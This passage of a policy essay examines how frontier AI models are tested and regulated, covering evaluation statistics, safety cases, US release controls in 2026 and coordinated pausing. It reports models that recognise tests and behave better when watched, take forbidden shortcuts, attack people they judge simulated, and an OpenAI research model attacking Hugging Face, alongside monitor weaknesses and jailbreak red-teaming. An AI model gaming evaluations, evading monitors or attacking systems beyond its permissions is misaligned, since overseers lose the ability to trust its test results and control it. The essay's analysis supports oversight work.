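Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To be equally confident that the model fails no more than once a day on average, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure, which would cost $30 million at $1 each.

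The trials also have to be independent. If the tester ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the 1,000 trials would provide only 50 separate pieces of evidence. The highest failure rate consistent with that evidence would be about 6%, or 600,000 failures a day. A report that gives the number of trials without the number of different scenarios can be misleading.

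Test scenarios must also resemble real use. Ordinary users ask for things no tester thought of, and malicious users look for weaknesses that testers missed. How much this matters depends on how serious the harm is. A company could tolerate 30,000 clumsy answers a day, but not 30,000 attempts to break into someone's computer.

### Models that suspect a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and whether it does is now the biggest doubt about behaviour evaluations. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

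If a model always behaved well when it had this suspicion, only 40 of the 1,000 clean trials would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The highest plausible failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%, or 700,000 failures a day. This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would.

Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion affected what the model did. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and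 32% for Opus 5. AISI's figure is higher partly because it also includes cases where the suspicion had no effect.

The same post criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the other test results up or down.

A model can look better than it is when it knows it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, quick experiment with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author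 calls the experiment very tentative, but such a large drop from one added line casts doubt on any test that a model can recognise.

It can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests with how they made similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose moved its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved it in the other. This might explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

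When AISI and Anthropic investigated July's incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If training was responsible, the improvement should carry over to real use, but much of it might not if the models behaved better because they recognised the test.

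Chinese developers have the same problem. Chow reported in June that their models had gone within a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, 2026).

One response is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends believable data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. This is worth doing, but models may improve at spotting tests faster than testers improve at disguising them. Measuring the difference in behavior directly seems more promising. Testers can run the same scenario with and without a hint that it is a test, or compare behavior in tests with behavior in real use. OpenAI has started to track this difference.

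Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the people involved aren't real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. In their experiments, however, it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Testers who dismissed attacks because the model thought the people were simulated would have discarded some of the most useful results.

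Testers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that this regularly revealed signs of rule-breaking and concealment during bad behaviour, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's inner workings, which a few days of remote access would not normally include.

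The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that tests before release are still necessary, but recommends relying mainly on staged release and monitoring in use. OpenAI already supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that look for misbehaviour. But monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

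### Testing the safeguards

A model with dangerous abilities may still be safe enough to release if its safeguards hold. Testers check the safeguards by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The UK government announced in December 2025 that AISI's red teamers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some attack.

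Determined attackers can usually break a model's safeguards eventually, so the most useful test result is how much effort it takes. If a safeguard takes seven hours to break, a team with one afternoon will report that it held. Test reports should therefore state the testers' time, skill and knowledge of the defences. Seven hours would deter a casual user but not a criminal group, and once one person succeeds, others can copy the method.

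The safeguards on internal use need testing too. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment, which is sensible because a fix for one weakness can fail or create another.

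### The safety case and its reviewers

Somebody then has to argue from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough for a stated use. This argument, the safety case, breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check. For the risk that a model undermines its developer's control, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four:

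- Training did not reward the model for undermining control.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect any reasoning about doing it.

Checking these claims takes training records, test results, logs of internal use and trials of the monitoring system. A developer needs all four claims to be true, which is demanding. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each claim and treats them as independent should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. The claims aren't fully independent, though, because a company that can't detect attempts to undermine its control can't be sure that none took place.

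A safety case is weak if no test result could have changed its conclusion. Developers can avoid this by writing down, before testing, which findings would make them abandon each claim. The case also has to address the way the model will be used. An argument that a model is safe as a public chatbot with filters does not show that the same model is safe when it runs experiments for the company's researchers without filters.

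Outside reviewers look for gaps in the argument, and they are more useful when they can get it corrected than when they only grade it. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers saw, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

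A reviewer who sees only documents can catch a bad inference but may miss a false or incomplete record. Embedded evaluators should help most here, because they can compare the claims in a safety case with what staff and systems actually do.

### Publishing the findings

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how difficult it is to publish findings about a developer's most sensitive work. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators report that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

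That is a reasonable worry, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its exercise with four developers earlier in the year went better, because the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in that report.

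Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain an assessment's conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Developers give up very little by granting these rights, so an evaluator should be wary of a developer that refuses them.

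But they don't replace the missing evidence. Somebody outside the company's management needs to see the full report, and for Transluce's pilot that will be the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the managers who run the tests, but it belongs to the organisation under review. A government regulator with secure systems could receive the same report without that conflict of interest.

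## Deciding whether a model may be released

Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh its test results against the benefits of releasing it. At present, the developer's management usually makes this decision. Under an approval or licensing regime, a public authority makes it, and the developer has to wait for the decision.

OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, but governments then lost interest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around a milder approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. Licensing returned to the debate in June 2026. President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, but within a month his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own.

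### How approval works

Approval of AI models is usually compared with approval of medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on their results. In the US, a drug company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before first testing a new drug on people, and it may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days. After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug for a stated use. The FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application. It can approve the drug, approve it on conditions such as further studies, or send a letter listing what is missing. A company that receives such a letter can do more work, appeal within the agency or go to court.

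An application for a frontier model would identify the exact version, its intended uses and its safeguards, and would include the safety case and the test results behind it. The regulator, perhaps after running some tests of its own, would compare this evidence with a standard it had already published.

The law also has to settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Suppose developers submit 25 models a year and the regulator can examine only 10. If silence counts as approval, 15 models a year go out unexamined. If silence counts as refusal, 15 models are still waiting at the end of the first year, and the next developer to apply will wait about a year and a half. Hiring more examiners would help much more than choosing the right default.

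A regulator also needs options besides approving or refusing a release. Suppose releasing a model would bring $2 billion of benefits but carry a 3% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $3 billion, so refusing is better than approving. If a preview for vetted customers kept a quarter of the benefits and a tenth of the risk, it would bring $0.5 billion of benefits for $0.3 billion of expected harm, leaving society $0.2 billion better off than a refusal would. The preview would also show how the model behaves in real use before anyone decides on a wider release.

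Appeals matter partly because officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster than for holding back a useful one, since people rarely find out what they missed. Regulators may therefore be too cautious, unless politicians or companies press them to approve models.

### What drug approval teaches

Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell the drug without them. The regulator sees evidence that a company might otherwise have kept to itself or never gathered. That would be valuable for AI, where outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

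Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. One difficulty is defining the product, because a pill stays the same after approval, while a developer can give a model new tools, new instructions or a small update every week. If every change needed fresh approval, the process would stall, but if none did, the approved version would soon be one that nobody was using.

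Other industries have partial answers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how US aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design separately from the manufacture of copies, and how nuclear regulators issue a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model and its safeguards together, then require a new application only for listed changes, such as letting the model run code without supervision.

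Carpenter and Ezell also point to harms whose probability nobody can estimate, risks that can spread, and the number of parties involved in building and using a model. Lyons (2026) also emphasizes uncertainty in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. Lyons argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a model can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs. Lyons adds that if developers can't eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, a government certificate offers "at most a false sense of security".

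That is a good reason not to certify any model as safe in general, but Lyons exaggerates the contrast. A trial of 3,000 people can rule out only side effects that affect more than about one person in 1,000, so the FDA approves drugs knowing that rarer side effects may turn up later. A regulator can also act on a danger that testers have already found without foreseeing every other one. For example, Mythos Preview's ability to break into major operating systems was a known danger before anyone outside Anthropic's chosen partners could use the model.

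Salvador (2024) notes in *Certified Safe* that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A regulator can check how well an AI system finds tumours in scans because that is its stated use, but a frontier model has no set list of uses to check. Salvador favours seriously considering an approval process for frontier models, but recommends several preparatory measures before a regulator tries it.

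Unlike a drug in storage awaiting approval, an AI model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face, though it was never a candidate for release. The FDA's 30-day check before human trials is therefore a better parallel than drug approval. For AI, a similar check would come before internal use or a risky experiment.

### Review without a veto, and self-certification

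A government could require a review but leave the decision to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint that would make evaluation compulsory but give the government no power to block a model. The developer could go ahead if the evaluation deadline passed. The institute notes that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

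A warning can change a developer's behaviour through liability even if the developer is free to ignore it. In the earlier example, a developer skipped a $0.5 billion check because a 40% chance of being found negligent made its expected damages only $0.4 billion. If the government had told it in a report to run the check, and a court would then be 90% likely to find it negligent for refusing, its expected damages would be $0.9 billion and it would run the check. This wouldn't work on a developer that couldn't pay or didn't expect to be sued. The institute sees liability as what would attach consequences to the blueprint's other duties, and criticises the blueprint for reducing liability to a single principle.

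Self-certification requires less work from the government. The EU's AI Act uses it for most "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. In a conformity assessment, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements, prepares technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies and puts a CE mark on it. An outside body must assess some systems, including certain biometric systems and AI in products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Authorities can inspect the documents later and order a company to fix or withdraw a system. Frontier models don't go through this process, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

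This system isn't yet in force. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was late technical standards. A company can't usefully certify that it meets an unfinished standard, and standards for catastrophic risk are further from completion than those for hiring software.

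| | Who decides on release | If the authority is late | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority | The law must choose between waiting and release | Delay, and abuse of the power to refuse |
| Review without a veto | The developer, after hearing the authority's view | The developer may release the model | The developer can ignore a warning |
| Self-certification | The developer, after declaring that it meets a standard | Nothing, because nobody is waiting | The developer judges its own work |

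### The United States in 2026

The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April alarmed cybersecurity officials. By May they had a draft order giving the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Trump rejected the draft and on 2 June signed a version that allowed 30 days.

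Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

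Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay in a law and policy journal, points out that the order's 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The coverage is also narrow, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify if it was poor at hacking.

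The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about every leading model on government computers would give hackers an attractive target.

On 12 June, when officials had barely begun to design the new process, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the US as an export. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

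*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces the decision to a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had apparently reported. The government feared that unapproved users could use it to reach Fable 5's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

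Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 and told the government about its plans in advance. At the government's request, it launched the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but didn't publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

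### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view in June.

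There is fairly strong evidence that the government could veto releases. Anthropic refused a request to hold back its models, and within days the government used a legal tool to take them off the market. Any developer planning a launch after that had to consider what officials would do if it refused. OpenAI called the request bad news but still complied, although it may have been glad to cooperate. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as the administration's approach.

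However, only two companies' models were involved, and Anthropic's customers were already using its models, so the June order was a recall rather than ex-ante oversight. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether later releases needed permission or whether officials just didn't object.

The government's power in June resembled licensing without the usual procedure. Companies could not look up the standard, and the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the administration itself knew what would satisfy it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from a law and policy institute, points out that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree. Appealing was also difficult, because the main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the court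 review that usually applies to government agencies.

An FDA-style regime would at least have told Anthropic what evidence to supply and given a reason for the refusal. Transformer thinks some form of licensing regime may be necessary, but calls the June version "the worst version of one".

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to give this power a legal basis. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

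| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Who decides | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The government | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it |
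| When | No general requirement to get approval first | Approval before release | Tests before internal use and before release |
| Status on 4 December | A revised version of a bill from July | Announced on 3 December | A discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began with the most bipartisan support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's revised version, though the two are still talking. The act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, which would leave developers a lot of freedom. But a regulator that can block a model without having set a standard would be in much the same position as the Commerce Department in June. Much would depend on how precisely the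 law defined a dangerous model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service) is the only full licensing bill. It would turn the administration's informal practice into a legal requirement. But because the requirement applies to release, a developer might never need approval for a model it kept for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The bill could have given someone authority over OpenAI's research model before July's attack, but only if running a test inside the company counted as internal deployment. A careful draft would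 cover such tests explicitly.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic calculates that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every four months. If that continues, models will be able to complete tasks more than 20 times as long by then.

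None of these proposals is law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect more hearings on technology once Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could still veto a bill. Celeste Maloy, who sponsors the SAFE AI Act, is so far the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

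### Should governments have this power?

Microsoft now supports compulsory government testing. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that the most advanced models need direct government scrutiny because their abilities may be new and governments hold relevant secret information. Governments would set the standards and keep the consequential decisions, but use methods developed by companies and independent testers. Microsoft also wants legislation to provide for increasingly strong measures, from requests for information and further tests to limits on computing power.

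Campaigners want something similar for less commercial reasons. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They regard voluntary access as a step forward, but one limited to what companies allow.

Lyons would be suspicious of Microsoft's motives. Large companies can afford to get a model approved, so a licensing scheme may protect them from smaller competitors. A $20 million application would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 40% to that of a $50 million one. A high coverage threshold would exempt the cheaper project, though it wouldn't help with delay. A large company can sell its other products while it waits for approval, but a start-up with one model has nothing else to sell.

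This argument also counts against the informal system. Just Security reports that lawyers at A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early and try to become trusted partners. Microsoft or OpenAI can do that much more easily than a company with no Washington office. Published criteria would reduce the advantage of being well connected, although the Just Security article warns that making the present process compulsory would further entrench the biggest firms.

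Lyons prefers to rely on companies' reputations, their commercial interests and lawsuits, and cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as proof that responsible companies will police themselves. That was a reasonable example in May, but one company's good decision offers little protection when several others face the same choice. Two months later, OpenAI missed repeated signs that its agents were out of control, despite having plenty of reason to avoid embarrassment.

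The Center for American Progress worries more that a president could abuse the power to refuse a release. It imagines the Republican National Committee getting early access to a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" while the Democratic National Committee gets none, or officials delaying a model while a competitor that the president's family has invested in goes ahead. The administration's history with Anthropic makes these fears harder to dismiss. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

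The centre accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, is more pessimistic and expects any such power to become a political tool, however good its designers' intentions. It would rely instead on the voluntary testing that CAISI already does, with developers sharing significantly more capable models a few weeks before release.

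The British government has also kept testing voluntary. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. But in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, amid concern that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Voluntary testing has given Britain's AI Security Institute access to many models with little political difficulty, but it also meant that a request from Washington could cut off that access. A British law making tests a condition of sale could have made that more difficult, though developers might then have launched later in Britain, or not at all.

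Another objection is that requiring approval will help China. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The delays were short, at 19 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI. The larger risk is probably that foreign customers will keep a Chinese alternative ready, because they saw Washington switch off a product they were using without warning them. A predictable review before launch would do less damage than a sudden recall.

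*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, tries to avoid both dangers by making vetting compulsory without giving the government a standing veto, a power it says the government already has in practice. The vetting would involve intelligence agencies and would check that safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe. It would produce much of the evidence that an approval regime does, but if a company disagreed with the findings and released the model anyway, officials would have to accept the release or use export controls again.

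### What US law allows

A president alone can't create a general licensing scheme for AI. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a scheme without a plausible basis in a statute, and Executive Order 14409 cites no such basis. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion through the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Export controls have a statute behind them, but extending rules about foreign trade to keep a product from Americans would be open to challenge.

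Even with a new law, developers could object on grounds of free speech. Government action that stops speech before anyone hears it is a prior restraint, and US courts are very reluctant to allow one. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein raised this objection to a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program, and a district court agreed that the program was a form of speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal ruling as distinguishing code that people write for each other to read from code that only instructs a machine, but the case left no binding precedent.

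Mark and Scher think that model weights resemble instructions to a machine and probably aren't protected as speech, while the algorithms that engineers write and discuss probably are. They expect an approval regime to survive a court challenge because courts are more tolerant of licensing with proper procedures than of a flat ban on publication. A law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

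The Supreme Court set out fairly clearly what counts as a proper procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that licensed films. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed period, go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. Judges may decide that a model isn't speech and that these rules don't apply. Including them anyway would make a law more likely to survive a court challenge, but the regulator would have to prove its case quickly.

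Mark and Scher worry mainly that rulemaking is too slow. Agencies often need months or years to make a rule, because they have to publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result in court. Congress could exempt updates to the tests from some of these steps.

### What a fair procedure would need

A fair procedure would start with a law stating which models need permission, who decides, and on what grounds they may refuse. Developers should be able to read the standard before they start training. The regulator may need to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train models to pass. It can still publish which dangers it tests for and how much risk it will accept.

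The body that writes the standard shouldn't be the only one that checks whether a model meets it. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA leads both tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessments to research centres funded by the government rather than by developers, while federal agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for deciding which companies are trusted partners. An extra assessor adds time, but these centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

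The regulator's deadline should run from the date the application is complete, so that neither side can gain by arguing about paperwork. If the regulator misses the deadline, the outcome could depend on how easily the developer can reverse the release. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, silence could count as permission, because the regulator can still order a withdrawal. If the developer plans to release the weights openly, it should have to wait for a decision, though perhaps it could ask a court to force one after another 30 days.

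Before refusing a release, the regulator should have to consider milder measures, such as a limited preview or stronger safeguards. If it still refuses, it should give its reasons in writing and list the changes that would reverse the decision. If the developer appeals, a judge with security clearance should be able to see the secret evidence and rule within weeks, because winning a year later would be worthless if the model were already obsolete. Regular reports to Congress would make it harder for an administration to favour one company over another.

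All of this needs staff. The US cybersecurity agency that the order made partly responsible for the tests had lost a third of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center, and the order provided no new money. Congress could charge developers an application fee, as the FDA does with drug companies, but it would then have to keep the regulator from treating developers as customers.

The regulator would still need an emergency power for dangers that appear after approval, but that power should expire quickly unless a court extends it. If such a law had applied in June, Amazon's report about Fable 5 could have led to a ten-day suspension. Officials would have had to show Anthropic the evidence, and Anthropic could have fixed the weakness or disputed that it mattered. To keep the models offline for the other nine days, the government would have had to persuade a judge that the danger remained.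 It might well have succeeded, but the need to strengthen its own computers would have been a weak argument for keeping a product from everyone else.

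## Getting competing developers to hold to the same checks

A developer that holds back a model to check it properly gives its rivals time to overtake it. A licensing law would make every company wait, but Congress hasn't passed one, and an American law couldn't stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. Developers could instead agree among themselves to run the same checks. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly supported slowing down, but any company that slowed down alone would lose a great deal.

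### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to finish a model, and each can run a full set of safety checks or skip them. If only one company skips, it reaches the market first and takes customers from the other. If both skip, neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of disaster. The table gives each company's payoff, with higher numbers being better:

| | B checks | B skips |
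|---|---|---|
| A checks | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A skips | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B runs the checks, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by running them too and 4 by skipping them. If B skips them, A gets 1 by checking and 2 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

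Promising to check doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty for skipping does. Suppose the penalty is 4 and the chance of detection is p, so the expected penalty for skipping is 4p. Skipping gains a company 1 whatever its rival does, so checking is the better choice when 4p exceeds 1, that is, when p exceeds 25%. If the chance of detection were only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 10, which is two and a half times the best payoff in the game. If nobody could detect skipping, no penalty would be large enough, so verification matters as much as the promise.

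The inspectors also have to be accurate. If they wrongly penalised 10% of the companies that did check, checking would cost 0.4 on average, and the chance of catching a company that didn't check would have to exceed 35%.

Companies release one model after another, so they can also punish each other for skipping checks. If A skips the checks once and B responds by skipping them in every later round, A gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 per round. A has reason to keep checking if it expects more than one further round and expects B to notice. But this threat is weak if a single round could settle the contest. A company that expects its next model to build all the later ones, for example, has little to fear from retaliation. Anthropic warns that the incentive to cheat on an AI pause is enormous because whoever carries on in secret could end up in the lead.

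The numbers are also based on the assumption that a company profits from being the only one to skip the checks. If executives thought that even one careless company could cause a disaster that hurt everyone, skipping alone might be worth 2 to them instead of 4. Each company would then want to run the checks if its rival ran them, and to skip them if its rival skipped. With these payoffs, A should run the checks if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to run them. No penalty is necessary, but each company needs good evidence about whether the other will run the checks.

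It isn't obvious which of these games the AI companies are playing, and their executives may disagree about it. Verification helps in both games, but penalties matter much more in the first.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, set out the best-known scheme for competing developers. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
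2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain work, such as further training or release.
3. The other developers learn about the failure and pause related work too.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The third step, a joint pause, protects a company that reports a problem. If a developer found a danger and paused alone, it would be in the position of the company that gets 1 while its rival gets 4, and it would have a reason not to look very hard for the next danger. A joint pause also makes sense for safety, because companies at the frontier use similar methods, and a capability that appears in one company's model may soon appear in the others'.

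Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the developers pause:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Outsiders may never learn that a model failed | Low, if each company decides alone |
| Agreement between developers | A promise to the other companies | Companies have to police their competitors | High |
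| One shared auditor | A promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | All the companies depend on one auditor's judgement | Lower, but still present |
| Legal requirement | The law | A legislature has to pass it, then keep it up to date | Low |

A shared auditor would raise the chance of catching violations, because the same people would test every company's models and could compare them. A law could raise both that chance and the penalty. A voluntary agreement does little to raise either, so it depends on companies that already want to pause.

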